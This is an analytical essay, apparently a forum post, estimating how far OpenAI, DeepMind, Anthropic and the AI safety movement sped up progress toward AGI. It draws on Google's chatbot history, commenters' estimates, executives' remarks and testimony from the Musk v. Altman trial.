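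Someone who knew only this history would have had little reason to expect a launch within six months. The best evidence that one was near is the plan of May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, when no rival's chatbot was pressing Google to launch. But we know of the plan from Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google fired after he published conversations with LaMDA and said that it was sentient. He says Google dropped the plan when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. If he is right, a chance controversy stopped Google from launching before ChatGPT. But an executive may merely have raised the idea, and it might have failed anyway, like all the earlier ones.

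Pichai gave his own estimate in October 2025, saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (NDTV, *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*). He was in a better position to know than anyone on LessWrong, but as chief executive he had a reason to say that Google was only slightly behind. He also said that the chatbot still had many problems, and that ChatGPT had excited him because it meant "the window had shifted", apparently meaning that the public would now accept a flawed chatbot from Google. Without ChatGPT, that shift would presumably not have happened then, and Google might have taken longer than a few months to launch.

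Fortune (2023) reported on 1 February 2023 that Google had told one of its AI teams in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". Five days later, and 68 days after ChatGPT's release, Google announced a test version of its chatbot, Bard. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) described Bard as Google's answer to OpenAI. Google could only have moved so fast if most of the technology was ready, so Bard is good evidence of what Google had built by then, but no evidence of when Google would have released it without a competitor.

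The commenter who estimated three to seven years seems to have underestimated this kind of reluctance. They gave OpenAI no credit for releasing its models because they thought the vast majority of companies would do the same with an impressive new technology. In a footnote, they acknowledged that Google hadn't released PaLM, which was probably the most powerful language model in the world for a time, but they expected this to change. They gave a 50% chance of a Google competitor to ChatGPT before 2024, and 90% before 2025. Google had already announced Bard three months before Critch's post, so the commenter either didn't think Bard was good enough to count or had written the footnote earlier.

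Google's refusals also shortened the likely delay by driving out the two people who most wanted to launch a chatbot. Shazeer said they had decided they would "have more luck launching stuff as a startup". In 2022, less than a year and a half after they left, their company, Character, released software that let people talk to imitations of figures such as Socrates. It didn't set off a boom, and a role-playing service isn't a general assistant. But it shows Google's executives couldn't keep the idea to themselves for long, because the people who understood it could leave.

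### Release and scaling

At Stanford in December 2025, Brin said Google had made two mistakes. It hadn't taken the transformer seriously enough after publishing it in 2017, and "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute". It was also "too scared" to give people a chatbot, because chatbots say dumb things. OpenAI invested in scaling transformers and released a chatbot to the public.

Much of the gap between six months and three to seven years arises because the two commenters considered different scenarios, so the estimates don't contradict each other. The commenter who said six months considered what would have happened if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT and GPT-4. In that scenario, GPT-3 still exists, rivals have had more than two years to study it, and Google has LaMDA and PaLM, so Google only has to overcome its fear of releasing a model. The other commenter removed GPT-3 as well.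 Google would then have had to decide for itself that a much larger language model was worth building before it faced the question of releasing one.

The evidence about Google's chatbot mostly concerns the first of these. It shows that by the end of 2022 the obstacle was permission to launch, which Google could grant within weeks when it had to. Google's record on scaling before GPT-3 is mixed. It had designed its own chips for years, and Brin said that few other companies had data centres as large as Google's. It had already used a lot of computing power for Meena, but its researchers had built Meena to hold a conversation. There is no sign that anyone senior at Google then wanted to find out what a language model a hundred times bigger could do.

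These pieces easily add up to a delay of around two years. If, without OpenAI, Google had published something like PaLM in October 2023, eighteen months late, and then hesitated for another year before releasing a chatbot, the public would have had one in October 2024, 23 months after ChatGPT. A three-year delay requires only a little more hesitation. A seven-year delay requires that Google kept hesitating until late 2029, and that Microsoft, Meta, the Chinese companies and every group of frustrated engineers who left to start their own companies failed to take advantage of it.

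The range should also extend below three years, because things could have gone faster in many ways. If Lemoine's story is accurate, Google could have released LaMDA to the public before ChatGPT had spring 2022 been less embarrassing for the company. So few organisations could release such a system that the date depended on a handful of executives, and one decision could have moved it by a year in either direction.

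### Rivals who had already seen OpenAI's work

All of this assumes that Google would have been where it was in 2022 even without OpenAI. But by then Google had spent years reading OpenAI's papers, hiring its people and competing with it, and some of what Google had may have been a response to OpenAI. If so, some of the six-month view's evidence that OpenAI wasn't needed is a result of OpenAI's own influence.

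OpenAI's influence is clearest at DeepMind, which Google owned. According to Hao, Irving brought a memo from OpenAI that argued for scaling up language models, and circulated it soon after he arrived at DeepMind. His colleagues there came to accept the argument because of GPT-3.

OpenAI's influence on Google is less clear. De Freitas began his chatbot around 2018 and had dreamed since childhood of computers that could hold a convincing conversation, so he hardly needed OpenAI to give him the idea. Google had also invented the transformer. But when Meena's developers asked for a limited release, they had OpenAI's cautious release of GPT-2 as a precedent. PaLM and the published version of LaMDA both came well after GPT-3, and Hao writes that GPT-3 had shocked Google's researchers because OpenAI had beaten them with their own invention.

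Cottier's estimate that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google by six months removes only part of this. Delaying PaLM by six months would move it to October 2022, still before ChatGPT. For Google to have been three years later without OpenAI, the rest of OpenAI's influence, including GPT-2, the scaling laws and Irving's memo, would have to have sped it up several times as much as GPT-3 did. That could be true, since those came first and helped make GPT-3 believable, but nobody has tried to measure it.

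Ellen's estimate has the same problem. He uses the hesitation of Google, Meta and the Chinese companies between 2020 and 2022 as evidence that they would have been slow without OpenAI. But OpenAI was already running the experiment for them. A company can reasonably let another fund an expensive experiment and copy it if it works, as Google did within ten weeks of ChatGPT. Without another company to watch, some of them might have tried sooner. LeCun's distaste was partly for OpenAI itself, and Meta might have been more receptive to a proposal from its own researchers if it hadn't looked like an imitation.

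They would also have had different employees. Brin credited OpenAI with a "super smart insight" in pursuing the technology, but added that "our people like Ilya" went there to do it. If Sutskever had stayed at Google, he might still have failed to persuade its leaders, since even Dean couldn't persuade them when he could point to GPT-3.

OpenAI's influence on other developers also makes it hard to use the speed of its imitators as evidence of how much time it saved. Ellen mentions that Connor Leahy, an outsider, could train his own version of GPT-2 from what OpenAI had published. His example shows that one determined person could do the engineering once somebody had described it, but not how much later someone else would have described it without OpenAI.

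Estimating how long a ChatGPT would have taken without OpenAI means forecasting what Google, a cautious company, would have done by itself. The forecast has to start around 2018, more than four years before the real ChatGPT, when OpenAI's language models had not yet made much impression. OpenAI had published the first GPT, but hardly anyone had noticed it. Google had the transformer, its own chips and one engineer's side project to build on.

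## DeepMind and the AI safety movement as a whole

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, was founded in 2010, so an estimate of its effect has to start further back than one for OpenAI. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate. The nearest ones are for the whole AI safety movement, the loose community of researchers, writers and donors who worry that advanced AI could be catastrophic. In forum threads from 2023 and 2025, people guessed that the movement had sped up AI by between six months and about five years.

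### Why DeepMind is the hardest lab to estimate

DeepMind came before OpenAI and Anthropic, so estimating its effect requires imagining a longer alternative history. Christiano and Habryka had to imagine only a few months without ChatGPT, and Cottier could see how long other companies took to match GPT-3. An estimate for DeepMind has to start before AlexNet and the transformer, when hardly any other company was trying to build AGI, and trace the consequences over sixteen years.

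Some of those consequences may not have brought AGI closer. DeepMind became famous for programs that played games, and OpenAI at first put much of its effort into similar work. Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during a legal dispute with Musk include a progress report from June 2017, mostly about the video game Dota 2 and a robotic hand. In it, Sutskever described "self play", in which AIs improve by competing with each other, as a key path to AGI. If DeepMind's success drew researchers towards games and away from language, it may have delayed the models that later mattered most. But OpenAI also learned from the Dota project that it would need far more computing power than it had imagined, and billions of dollars to pay for it. That led OpenAI to set up the for-profit company in which Microsoft invested, and the investment helped pay for GPT-3.

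DeepMind's largest effect on the time to AGI may have come through the labs that followed it. Suppose OpenAI brought AGI two years closer, and there was an even chance that without DeepMind nobody would have founded OpenAI or a similar lab. DeepMind would then have brought AGI an expected one year closer through OpenAI alone. Someone who thinks Musk and Altman would have started a lab anyway would put that figure close to zero. Any estimate of DeepMind's effect is therefore uncertain both because we don't know how much OpenAI sped up AGI and because we don't know whether it would have been founded without DeepMind.

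### How each lab led to the next

The safety movement contributed to DeepMind's early funding mainly by introducing Legg and Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. According to a book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected superhuman AI. Legg introduced him there to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year and won Thiel's attention by talking about chess. Thiel later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider.

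Altman also gave Yudkowsky some of the credit. In a February 2023 tweet reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot, he wrote that Yudkowsky "helped deepmind get funded" at a time when AGI was far outside respectable discussion. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, also invested in DeepMind. He has said that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

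The introduction's importance depends on how long DeepMind would otherwise have gone without money. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history recounts that Thiel stopped investing in late 2012, partly because he thought AI had become too mainstream. In 2014 Google bought the company, although Facebook had offered more and Musk had also tried to buy it. Hassabis chose Google mainly because he trusted it to provide enough computing power. If DeepMind had found no backer in 2010, it could probably have found one within three or four years, provided the founders had kept trying.

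Fear of DeepMind influenced both OpenAI's founding and how fast it tried to move. Musk remained bitter about his failed attempt to buy DeepMind. In 2015 he and another investor, Reid Hoffman, heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board. They then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt double-crossed. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that talented people would take notice.

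But even without DeepMind, Google would have been a frightening rival to OpenAI. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, while OpenAI had 600. DeepMind had needed to rent 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. Musk had also reacted strongly to Google co-founder Larry Page, who thought it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Musk might therefore have wanted a counterweight to Google even if it had never bought DeepMind.

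It's also unclear how much OpenAI's founding depended on the safety movement rather than on the worries of a few rich individuals. In November 2015 Altman did propose that its bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Some people on LessWrong credit OpenAI's founding to conferences organised by people in effective altruism (EA). One commenter there replied that "there were EA events where key players talked" is a much weaker claim than "without EA, OpenAI would not exist", and asked for details. The same commenter thought the movement had definitely played a substantial role in founding Anthropic.

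Anthropic's link to OpenAI is the best documented, since all seven of its founders came from there. Their reasons for leaving are less clear. Christiano left OpenAI at about the same time to do more theoretical research. In *AMA*, a question session he held in spring 2021, someone asked him why so many people had left at once. He answered that it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" but that he was hesitant to speak for the others.

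DeepMind's progress had alarmed OpenAI's founders, but OpenAI later hurried DeepMind in turn. Five months after ChatGPT came out, Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" and complained that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on DeepMind's lawn. Because the labs influenced each other, it is hard to say which lab deserves the credit or blame for anything that happened after 2022.

### Why adding up the labs' shifts goes wrong

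Each lab helped bring about the next, so an estimate for one can include the effects of the others. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2032 (an invented date), that Anthropic could not have existed without OpenAI, and that OpenAI could not have existed without DeepMind.

| Lab removed | Other labs that disappear with it | AGI arrives | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | none | 2033 | 1 year |
| OpenAI | Anthropic | 2035 | 3 years |
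| DeepMind | OpenAI and Anthropic | 2036 | 4 years |

Each row is correct on its own, but the three shifts add up to eight years, while removing all three labs delays AGI by only four years, to 2036. The sum is too large because it counts Anthropic's year three times and OpenAI's own contribution twice. To get a total that makes sense, we have to remove the labs one after another and count only the extra delay at each step. Removing Anthropic delays AGI by one year, removing OpenAI as well adds two more, and removing DeepMind adds another, for a total of four.

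Adding the labs' separate shifts can also give a total that is too small. Suppose two labs would each reach AGI in 2032 and the next competitor would get there in 2035. Removing either lab changes nothing, because the other still arrives in 2032. Their separate shifts add up to zero, but removing both delays AGI by three years. OpenAI and Anthropic may be roughly in this position now that their best models are tied, so adding their shifts could understate their combined effect. Nobody knows whether this error is bigger than the one from the history of their founding, which makes the sum too large.

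### The movement's share of progress

Estimates for the whole movement avoid this problem because they remove everything at once. People usually make them by asking how much of AI's progress the movement is responsible for.

In the 2021 question session, someone asked Christiano to suppose that, a hundred years later, his research had clearly turned out to be harmful, and to explain why. He thought it much more likely that his work wouldn't matter. He argued that even if he spent all his time trying to push AI forward, he would be "a small part of that effort", but he was a much larger part of the work that people would miss if AI moved too fast. He was also sceptical that people often change the world enormously by accident, because doing so on purpose usually takes a lot of effort.

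He listed some ways he might have done harm, roughly from most to least plausible. The last was that alignment techniques might bring dangerous AI sooner, either because AI couldn't have much impact without them or because they would let companies profit from AI. Less than two years later, Habryka made almost the same complaint about RLHF.

Christiano assumes that safety researchers contribute about as much to progress as anyone else. In a reply, someone who appears to be Beth Barnes, later the founder of the AI evaluation organisation METR, disagreed. She argued that if the movement was broadly right about AI, it was right about some important things that other researchers were surprisingly wrong about. A few people who understand where the field is going might therefore contribute as much as a much larger group who don't. She accepted his overall point but thought he sometimes overestimated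 how obvious things were to everyone else.

GPT-3 is a good example of what she had in mind, since OpenAI took scaling seriously early, while others had the money but weren't convinced. Her argument can change the estimates considerably. If safety-minded people are 1% of the field and each contributes as much as ten ordinary researchers, they account for about 9% of progress.

Habryka thought the share was larger than that. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), he and a colleague explained why their organisation was closing its Berkeley offices for people working on AI risk. Habryka wrote that the movement had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this seemed to have had a large effect on timelines, though he was quite uncertain. In a message from October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, he wrote that people worried about AGI were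 responsible for "a very substantial fraction of progress" towards it. He suspected that thinking about AGI all day made them better at building it. He thought it somewhat less likely that the explanation was that the movement attracts clever people who are open to strange ideas and would be good at AI research anyway.

In a later LessWrong thread, someone repeated Christiano's argument that safety researchers are only a small part of the field. A critic replied that this might have been plausible before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, but that those two companies accounted for a huge proportion of the decade's progress and were closely tied to the safety movement. The critic wanted to count helping to found a lab as work on AI capabilities, and thought that leaving it out would make every estimate of the movement's effect far too low.

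The other commenter agreed about the past but not about the future. When Yudkowsky was writing about AGI in 2008, few people took it seriously, so he was a large part of the discussion and could have a large effect. The movement did only a small fraction of all AI research, but a much larger fraction of the research by people who believed in AGI, which is how it helped create the labs. Now that belief in AGI is widespread, someone who joins the field because of safety adds much less.

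The critic answered that believing in AGI because it's respectable is different from thinking for oneself about what comes next. Most researchers, even at DeepMind and OpenAI, still didn't take recursive self-improvement seriously because it sounded weird. People at Anthropic did, and the critic thought this had helped them catch up from far behind. That advantage has probably shrunk, since the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic now discuss self-improving AI in public.

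The argument about newcomers hardly affects estimates of how much the movement has already shortened the time to AGI. The critic's point about founding labs matters a great deal, but it doesn't justify crediting the movement with everything the labs did. In the thread about the Lightcone offices, one commenter listed people who would have worked on AI even if LessWrong had never existed, including Sutskever, Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. OpenAI gathered some of the best researchers already in the field and had them work on AGI. There are also fewer examples of the movement speeding up AI outside the labs. In the comments on *the toxoplasma of agi doom and capabilities*, a sceptic accepted that OpenAI had sped up AI, but asked whether worry about AI had led to anything else on that scale.

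### From a share of progress to a number of years

A share of progress can be turned into a shift, at least roughly. Suppose the movement contributed a fraction s of the progress made over T years, and nobody would have replaced it. The same progress would then have taken T/(1 − s) years, so the shift is

T × s/(1 − s).

Contributing 5% of the progress made over ten years shortens the time to AGI by about six months, contributing 9% shortens it by one year, a third by five years, and half by ten years. If other people would have done half of the contributed work anyway, contributing a third has the same effect as contributing a sixth, and the reduction falls from five years to two.

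These figures cover most of the guesses in the Lightcone thread. One commenter, who was "very angry about what happened", thought the speed-up was around five years in expectation. Another had gathered from a conversation that Habryka suspected more than a decade, and asked him if that was right. A commenter who was apparently Habryka replied that a decade in expectation seemed "quite extreme", and gave perhaps a 3% chance that the movement had sped up AGI by more than ten years. This commenter saw no argument for more than a decade unless hardware had stopped improving, because computing would otherwise become cheap enough for someone to try. A third commenter had assumed people were thinking of ten to forty years and was surprised that the guesses were so low, but nobody in the exchange defended a number like that.

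Anyone who accepts both the average of five years and the 3% chance of a shift of more than a decade has to think that a shift of several years is likely. The average can't come mainly from a small chance of an enormous effect. Even if the shifts of more than a decade averaged twenty years, they would contribute only 0.6 years to the overall average, and the shift would have to average about four and a half years in all other cases.

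The commenter who had asked Habryka about the decade gave a lower estimate. Even if the movement had given AGI research a ten-year head start, this commenter thought, a world without it would reach AGI less than four years after ours. Video games would still have created a market for powerful chips, so researchers who started late could have repeated the same steps much faster on much better hardware. The commenter acknowledged that this argument could fail if progress had depended on a long series of ideas, each building on the last, because better chips wouldn't have sped that up much.

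### A history without the movement

The story mentioned earlier, about a world without the three labs, takes this argument to its conclusion. It was published on the forums in 2025 in reply to people who blame Yudkowsky and effective altruists for speeding up AI. In the story, Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis or Altman, leading researchers never start to worry, and only science fiction writers take AGI seriously.

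AlexNet still appears in this world, and so does the transformer, which catches on because it is easy to run on many chips at once and to build into products. Companies use reinforcement learning for routing traffic and selling advertising instead of playing Go. In 2021 cloud providers quietly start selling language models somewhat better than GPT-2, and everyone regards these models as clever parrots. By 2023 hobbyists are training bigger ones on stolen data and getting much better results, but they can't afford to continue. Over the next two years the large companies copy them. Models reach the level of GPT-3.5 in 2025 and the size of GPT-4 in 2026.

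Progress then speeds up sharply. By the start of 2027, companies have spent billions and use "GPT-6 level" models internally, while the public thinks AI has plateaued. The story never gives a date for AGI, but by 2028 the world has "mostly caught up" with the *AI 2027* scenario, and people are handing control of their infrastructure to systems they don't understand.

The fictional counterparts of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each arrive about three years later than the real models. The companies in the story then get from GPT-4 to GPT-6 in about one year, whereas OpenAI needed three and a half. (The story predates GPT-6, so this comparison is loose.) Without that faster progress, AGI would arrive about three years late in the story instead of hardly late at all.

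One of the story's two reasons for the leap is that training has become cheap. A model the size of GPT-4 costs several million dollars in 2026, whereas the real one cost a hundred million or more. Costs fell about that fast between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, sevenfold in two years, but partly because of methods people had worked out by building large language models. In the story, hardly anyone has been building them.

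The other reason is that chips are plentiful. In reality, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the story, European regulators pressure ASML during the pandemic into licensing its technology to Intel, Nvidia, TSMC and others, which removes the bottleneck just before the boom. The licensing has little to do with whether the safety movement existed, so, as one commenter pointed out, the alternative history seems to need more than one change. If ASML kept its monopoly, companies that suddenly wanted to spend billions in 2027 would have to wait for chips, and more of the three-year delay would remain.

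The story shows what would have to happen for the world to catch up like this, but not how likely that is. The author chose each event, and another author could have written an equally readable story in which ASML keeps its monopoly and AGI arrives ten years late. Detail makes a history feel more convincing, but each additional event it requires makes it less likely.

The most substantial objection in the comments was that the story changes too much. One commenter guessed that without Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, or anyone like them, AI in 2025 would have been perhaps six months to a year behind where it was. Different people and companies would have led, and they would have paid less attention to the danger. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in philosophy classes and science fiction, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was a major cultural event, and writers such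 as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were predicting when computers would overtake people. On this view, Yudkowsky introduced founders to funders a little sooner than someone else would have. Another commenter imagined a different route to large models, in which a company like Replika, which sells AI companions, discovers that its customers also want help with essays and homework.

A defender of the story asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, if they had led AI, would really have concentrated on language models.

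That doubt is a good reason to question the estimate of six months to a year. Many people had heard of thinking machines by 2010, and many companies could have afforded to build GPT-3 by 2020, but only OpenAI built it. Because the ideas were familiar, it's likely that somebody would have tried to build AGI eventually, but their familiarity is much weaker evidence that somebody would have risked a large budget on it within a year of when OpenAI did.

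## What founders and investors say about their own effect

The three labs' founders, leaders and investors have often talked about how they changed AI, but seldom give numbers. Anthropic's founders acknowledged that their research could speed up AI progress but did not estimate by how much. The investor Garry Tan and Demis Hassabis have each mentioned a decade, but neither was estimating how much earlier AGI will come because of a particular lab. Tan was talking about when the public would have got access to AI, and Hassabis was comparing what happened with what he would have liked to happen.

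### Two claims of a decade

Tan runs Y Combinator, a start-up investment company that Altman used to run. He has claimed that without OpenAI, AI would have stayed inside Google "for another decade". He means that the public wouldn't have been able to use it. Google's researchers could still have kept improving their models, so AGI might have arrived on nearly the same date.

A decade seems too long even as an estimate of how much sooner the public got access. Ten years from ChatGPT's release is late 2032, three years beyond the LessWrong commenter's range of three to seven years. The two people keenest to release Google's chatbot had also already left Google and launched their own.

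Pichai's "few months" and Tan's decade describe the same gap. If "a few" means three, Tan's figure is forty times as long. According to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*, Pichai was speaking on stage with Salesforce head Marc Benioff, who had just reminded the audience that a "little company in San Francisco" had overtaken Google. Pichai had reason to make the gap sound small, but he knew Google's plans, while Tan was guessing about them from outside the company.

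Tan also admires OpenAI. In June 2025 he told Altman that it was "a true inspiration" for ambitious people, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. His business depends on small companies doing what big ones won't, and OpenAI is an excellent example of this. Tan means his ten-year figure as praise, though a critic could cite it against OpenAI.

Hassabis told the Guardian in 2025 that he would have liked AI to stay in the lab. The video journalist Cleo Abram asked him about this remark in April 2026, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*. He described an ideal in which the best scientists built AGI together, as physicists do at CERN, and made sure they understood each step before taking the next. Meanwhile, the public would have benefited from specialised systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He thought this might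 have taken "maybe a decade" longer, or even two. Instead, he said, ChatGPT had led to a "ferocious commercial pressure race" that had made progress much faster.

Hassabis was comparing the real world with his ideal, so his remarks don't show that ChatGPT brought AGI ten or twenty years closer. The world would probably not have followed that ideal without ChatGPT either, because Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese companies would still have been competitors. He also mentioned the rivalry between the United States and China as a separate source of pressure.

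Still, even a small chance of his ideal coming true would affect the estimate. If a path that would have taken ten to twenty years longer had a 1% chance, and ChatGPT eliminated it, that alone would add five to ten weeks to the time ChatGPT is expected to have cut. This is more than Christiano's entire estimate for ChatGPT. A 10% chance would add one to two years, but I doubt anyone could defend 10% for late 2022, when several large companies already had similar models.

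A pause for safety work may have been more likely before OpenAI existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in June 2025 that Hassabis had planned to reach AGI first and then use the lead to work on safety. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports Kokotajlo's view that OpenAI's founders "torpedoed" this plan because they didn't trust Hassabis with so much power. Pausing is easier for a company that is far ahead than for one with a close rival. If DeepMind would have paused for two years, then OpenAI brought AGI two years closer by preventing the pause, in addition to anything it did to speed up research.

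However, Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after its founding, and he pointed to emails from the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI. The emails are good evidence of what the founders feared, but they can't show that DeepMind would have paused. Google owned DeepMind, and Google's shareholders might not have wanted to wait two years for the most valuable technology in the world.

Hassabis has also said that AGI is "pretty much on track" with the twenty-year forecast Legg made in 2010, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. This is compatible with the race having saved ten or twenty years if Legg was forecasting what would actually happen, competition included. AGI would then come around 2030, as Legg expected, instead of in the 2040s or around 2050 on the careful path. But if Hassabis thinks a forecast made before OpenAI existed is still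 about right, he can't think that OpenAI's arrival moved the date much from what DeepMind expected in 2010.

The head of Google's AI work has an interest in saying that another company started the race. By June 2026 he was worrying publicly about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs, which include Google, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). His admissions about Google's own misjudgments are more useful because they don't serve that interest. He told Abram that Google had "fairly equivalent systems" when ChatGPT came out but was too aware of their flaws to see that people would want them. He also said that DeepMind had expected to need one, two or three more breakthroughs before AI could handle language and abstract concepts, but that transformers and some reinforcement learning turned out to be enough. A lab that is waiting for a breakthrough has little reason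 to spend heavily on scaling what it already has, so this supports the view that DeepMind would have been slow to build a GPT-3 by itself.

### Whether somebody else would have done it

Musk is the only founder to have said plainly that he sped AI up. In an interview The Economist published on 23 July 2026, transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which had "more or less a monopoly on AI". He said that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later departure from it, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention", but he did not say by how much.

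After taking responsibility for speeding AI up, he said that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI". If that's right, AI would have sped up without him, and founding OpenAI may have shifted the timeline only a little. He also said he couldn't stop AI's progress even if he wanted to.

Musk's claim about his intention is also weaker than some coverage suggested. *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (The News International, 2026) described an AI race that he had "hoped to slow down", but in this part of the transcript he says only that he hadn't meant to speed AI up. In February 2016 he was urging OpenAI's leaders to hurry because DeepMind was so far ahead. OpenAI had to keep up with Google to act as a counterweight, so he could have foreseen some acceleration even if he didn't want it.

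Musk had lost his lawsuit against OpenAI two months before the interview, and his own AI company, xAI, competes with all three labs. His admission that he hastened a technology he has long warned about is more believable because it is embarrassing. But it also gives him a large part in the history of AI, and he said he decided to "join the club" and build AI himself because acceleration was inevitable. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* noted that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests".

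Altman has made a stronger case that nobody else was about to do what OpenAI did. In Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* (2024), he told Tan that OpenAI set out to build AGI when people in the field weren't allowed to say such a thing. OpenAI had far fewer resources than DeepMind, he said, so it had to concentrate on one approach. In June 2025 he said that 99% of the world had thought OpenAI was crazy. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, he wrote that after ChatGPT and GPT-4, AGI was suddenly "no longer a crazy thing to consider". He also said that OpenAI's policy of releasing early versions to the public, controversial at first, had become the industry standard.

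These claims are about what other people believed and did, and they fit the evidence about GPT-3 and Google's chatbot. They don't show how long the disbelief would have lasted. Even if 99% of people thought AGI was crazy, one rich company among the remaining 1% would have been enough to start the same work.

Altman made a more informative remark in December 2025, because it concerns Google. He said that if Google had decided to take OpenAI seriously in 2023, it could have "smashed" the company (Silicon Canals). Google had already declared a code red and announced Bard by then, so Altman apparently thought that even ChatGPT hadn't made Google take OpenAI fully seriously. If he's right, Google might have hesitated for much longer without ChatGPT. But he was also saying that Google could have caught up quickly once it tried, which would make OpenAI easier to replace.

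Altman's incentives depend on his audience. Investors and recruits like to hear that OpenAI did something nobody else would have done. People who think AGI is dangerous are more likely to forgive him if somebody else was going to build it anyway. Even the story about Google could help OpenAI as it prepares to sell shares, since it makes the company's survival more impressive.

Investors can more easily argue that they were replaceable, because one person's money is much like another's. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million. In April 2023 he told Semafor (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*) that he had mixed feelings about investing. He was glad to have a company focused on safety, but he said "this is proliferation", since another competitor might speed up development. His general strategy had been to "displace money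 that doesn't care".

That strategy depends on careless investors having been ready to fund the company. If they were, Tallinn's money changed who owned it but not how fast it grew. He later argued this in a forum discussion, writing that critics wrongly assume AI would have developed much more slowly without his investments. He thought that if he had declined, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. He acknowledged that investors who cared about safety might have helped with early recruiting, though he wasn't sure.

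This is convincing about the money. Google had put $300 million into Anthropic by the time of the Semafor interview, so the company evidently didn't depend on people like Tallinn for long. It is less convincing about recruiting, because researchers who cared about safety may have been more willing to join a company Tallinn had endorsed, and they were harder to replace than his money. Tallinn isn't a neutral judge, since he profits from his stakes in AI companies and gives much of the money to AI safety. But his two positions are consistent, because Anthropic may have sped up AI even if his investment in it didn't.

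### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Several OpenAI founders testified in April and May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman and Brockman, which accused them of abandoning OpenAI's non-profit mission. According to SecurityWeek, the judge warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about AI's dangers. The trial doesn't seem to have produced an estimate of how much OpenAI sped up AI, but some of the testimony bears on the question indirectly.

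Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). He was exaggerating, because Facebook already had a research group under LeCun, and OpenAI itself hired excellent people within months. If he had been right, only Google could have replaced OpenAI, and the delay without OpenAI would have depended entirely on how cautious Google was.

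Altman testified that adopting a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). If so, OpenAI would have scaled its models much more slowly as a pure non-profit, and GPT-3 might have come later or not at all. This is probably the most useful testimony about speed, because Microsoft's billion dollars went through the new structure and paid for GPT-3's computing power. It isn't evidence of how fast AI would have progressed without OpenAI, though. Musk said he hadn't opposed a for-profit arm as long as it stayed subordinate to the non-profit.

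Musk also claimed credit for what his donations made possible. He said he had given OpenAI $38 million, "which they used to create an $800 billion for-profit company". His donations were less than 4% of what Microsoft invested in 2019, although early money can matter more because it lets a company start at all. According to *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026), he was seeking $134 billion in damages, about 3,500 times his donations, and his case looked better the more OpenAI owed to him.

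According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer tried to undermine Musk's account of his motives by suggesting that Musk's concerns about safety sharpened whenever somebody else was in control. This may help a jury decide whom to trust, but Musk's reasons for founding OpenAI don't change its effect on the pace of AI.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the only expert Musk called to testify about AI itself in his OpenAI case, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026). Musk's side paid him $5,000 an hour. Russell testified that the "winner take all" struggle between companies was itself a threat to humanity. That claim is about how dangerous the race is, and it could be true even if the race would have been just as fast with different companies in it.

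A jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman in May (Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't establish whether OpenAI shortened the time to AGI.

### What insiders are in a position to know

Testifying under oath makes people more careful when they describe what they did and said, because documents or other witnesses can contradict them. It has much less effect on claims about what would otherwise have happened. For example, Altman may honestly believe that a non-profit could never have raised the money, and no document from 2019 could prove him wrong.

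Insiders are most reliable about why their own organisation made a decision. People close to OpenAI could say that a rumour about Anthropic made Altman hurry, but they couldn't know when Google would have released a chatbot. People inside the rival companies are better placed to judge that, though even they have to guess how they would have reacted if events had gone differently. Records from the time are usually more reliable than later memories, so Musk's emails from 2016 are a better guide to his intentions than what he said ten years later.

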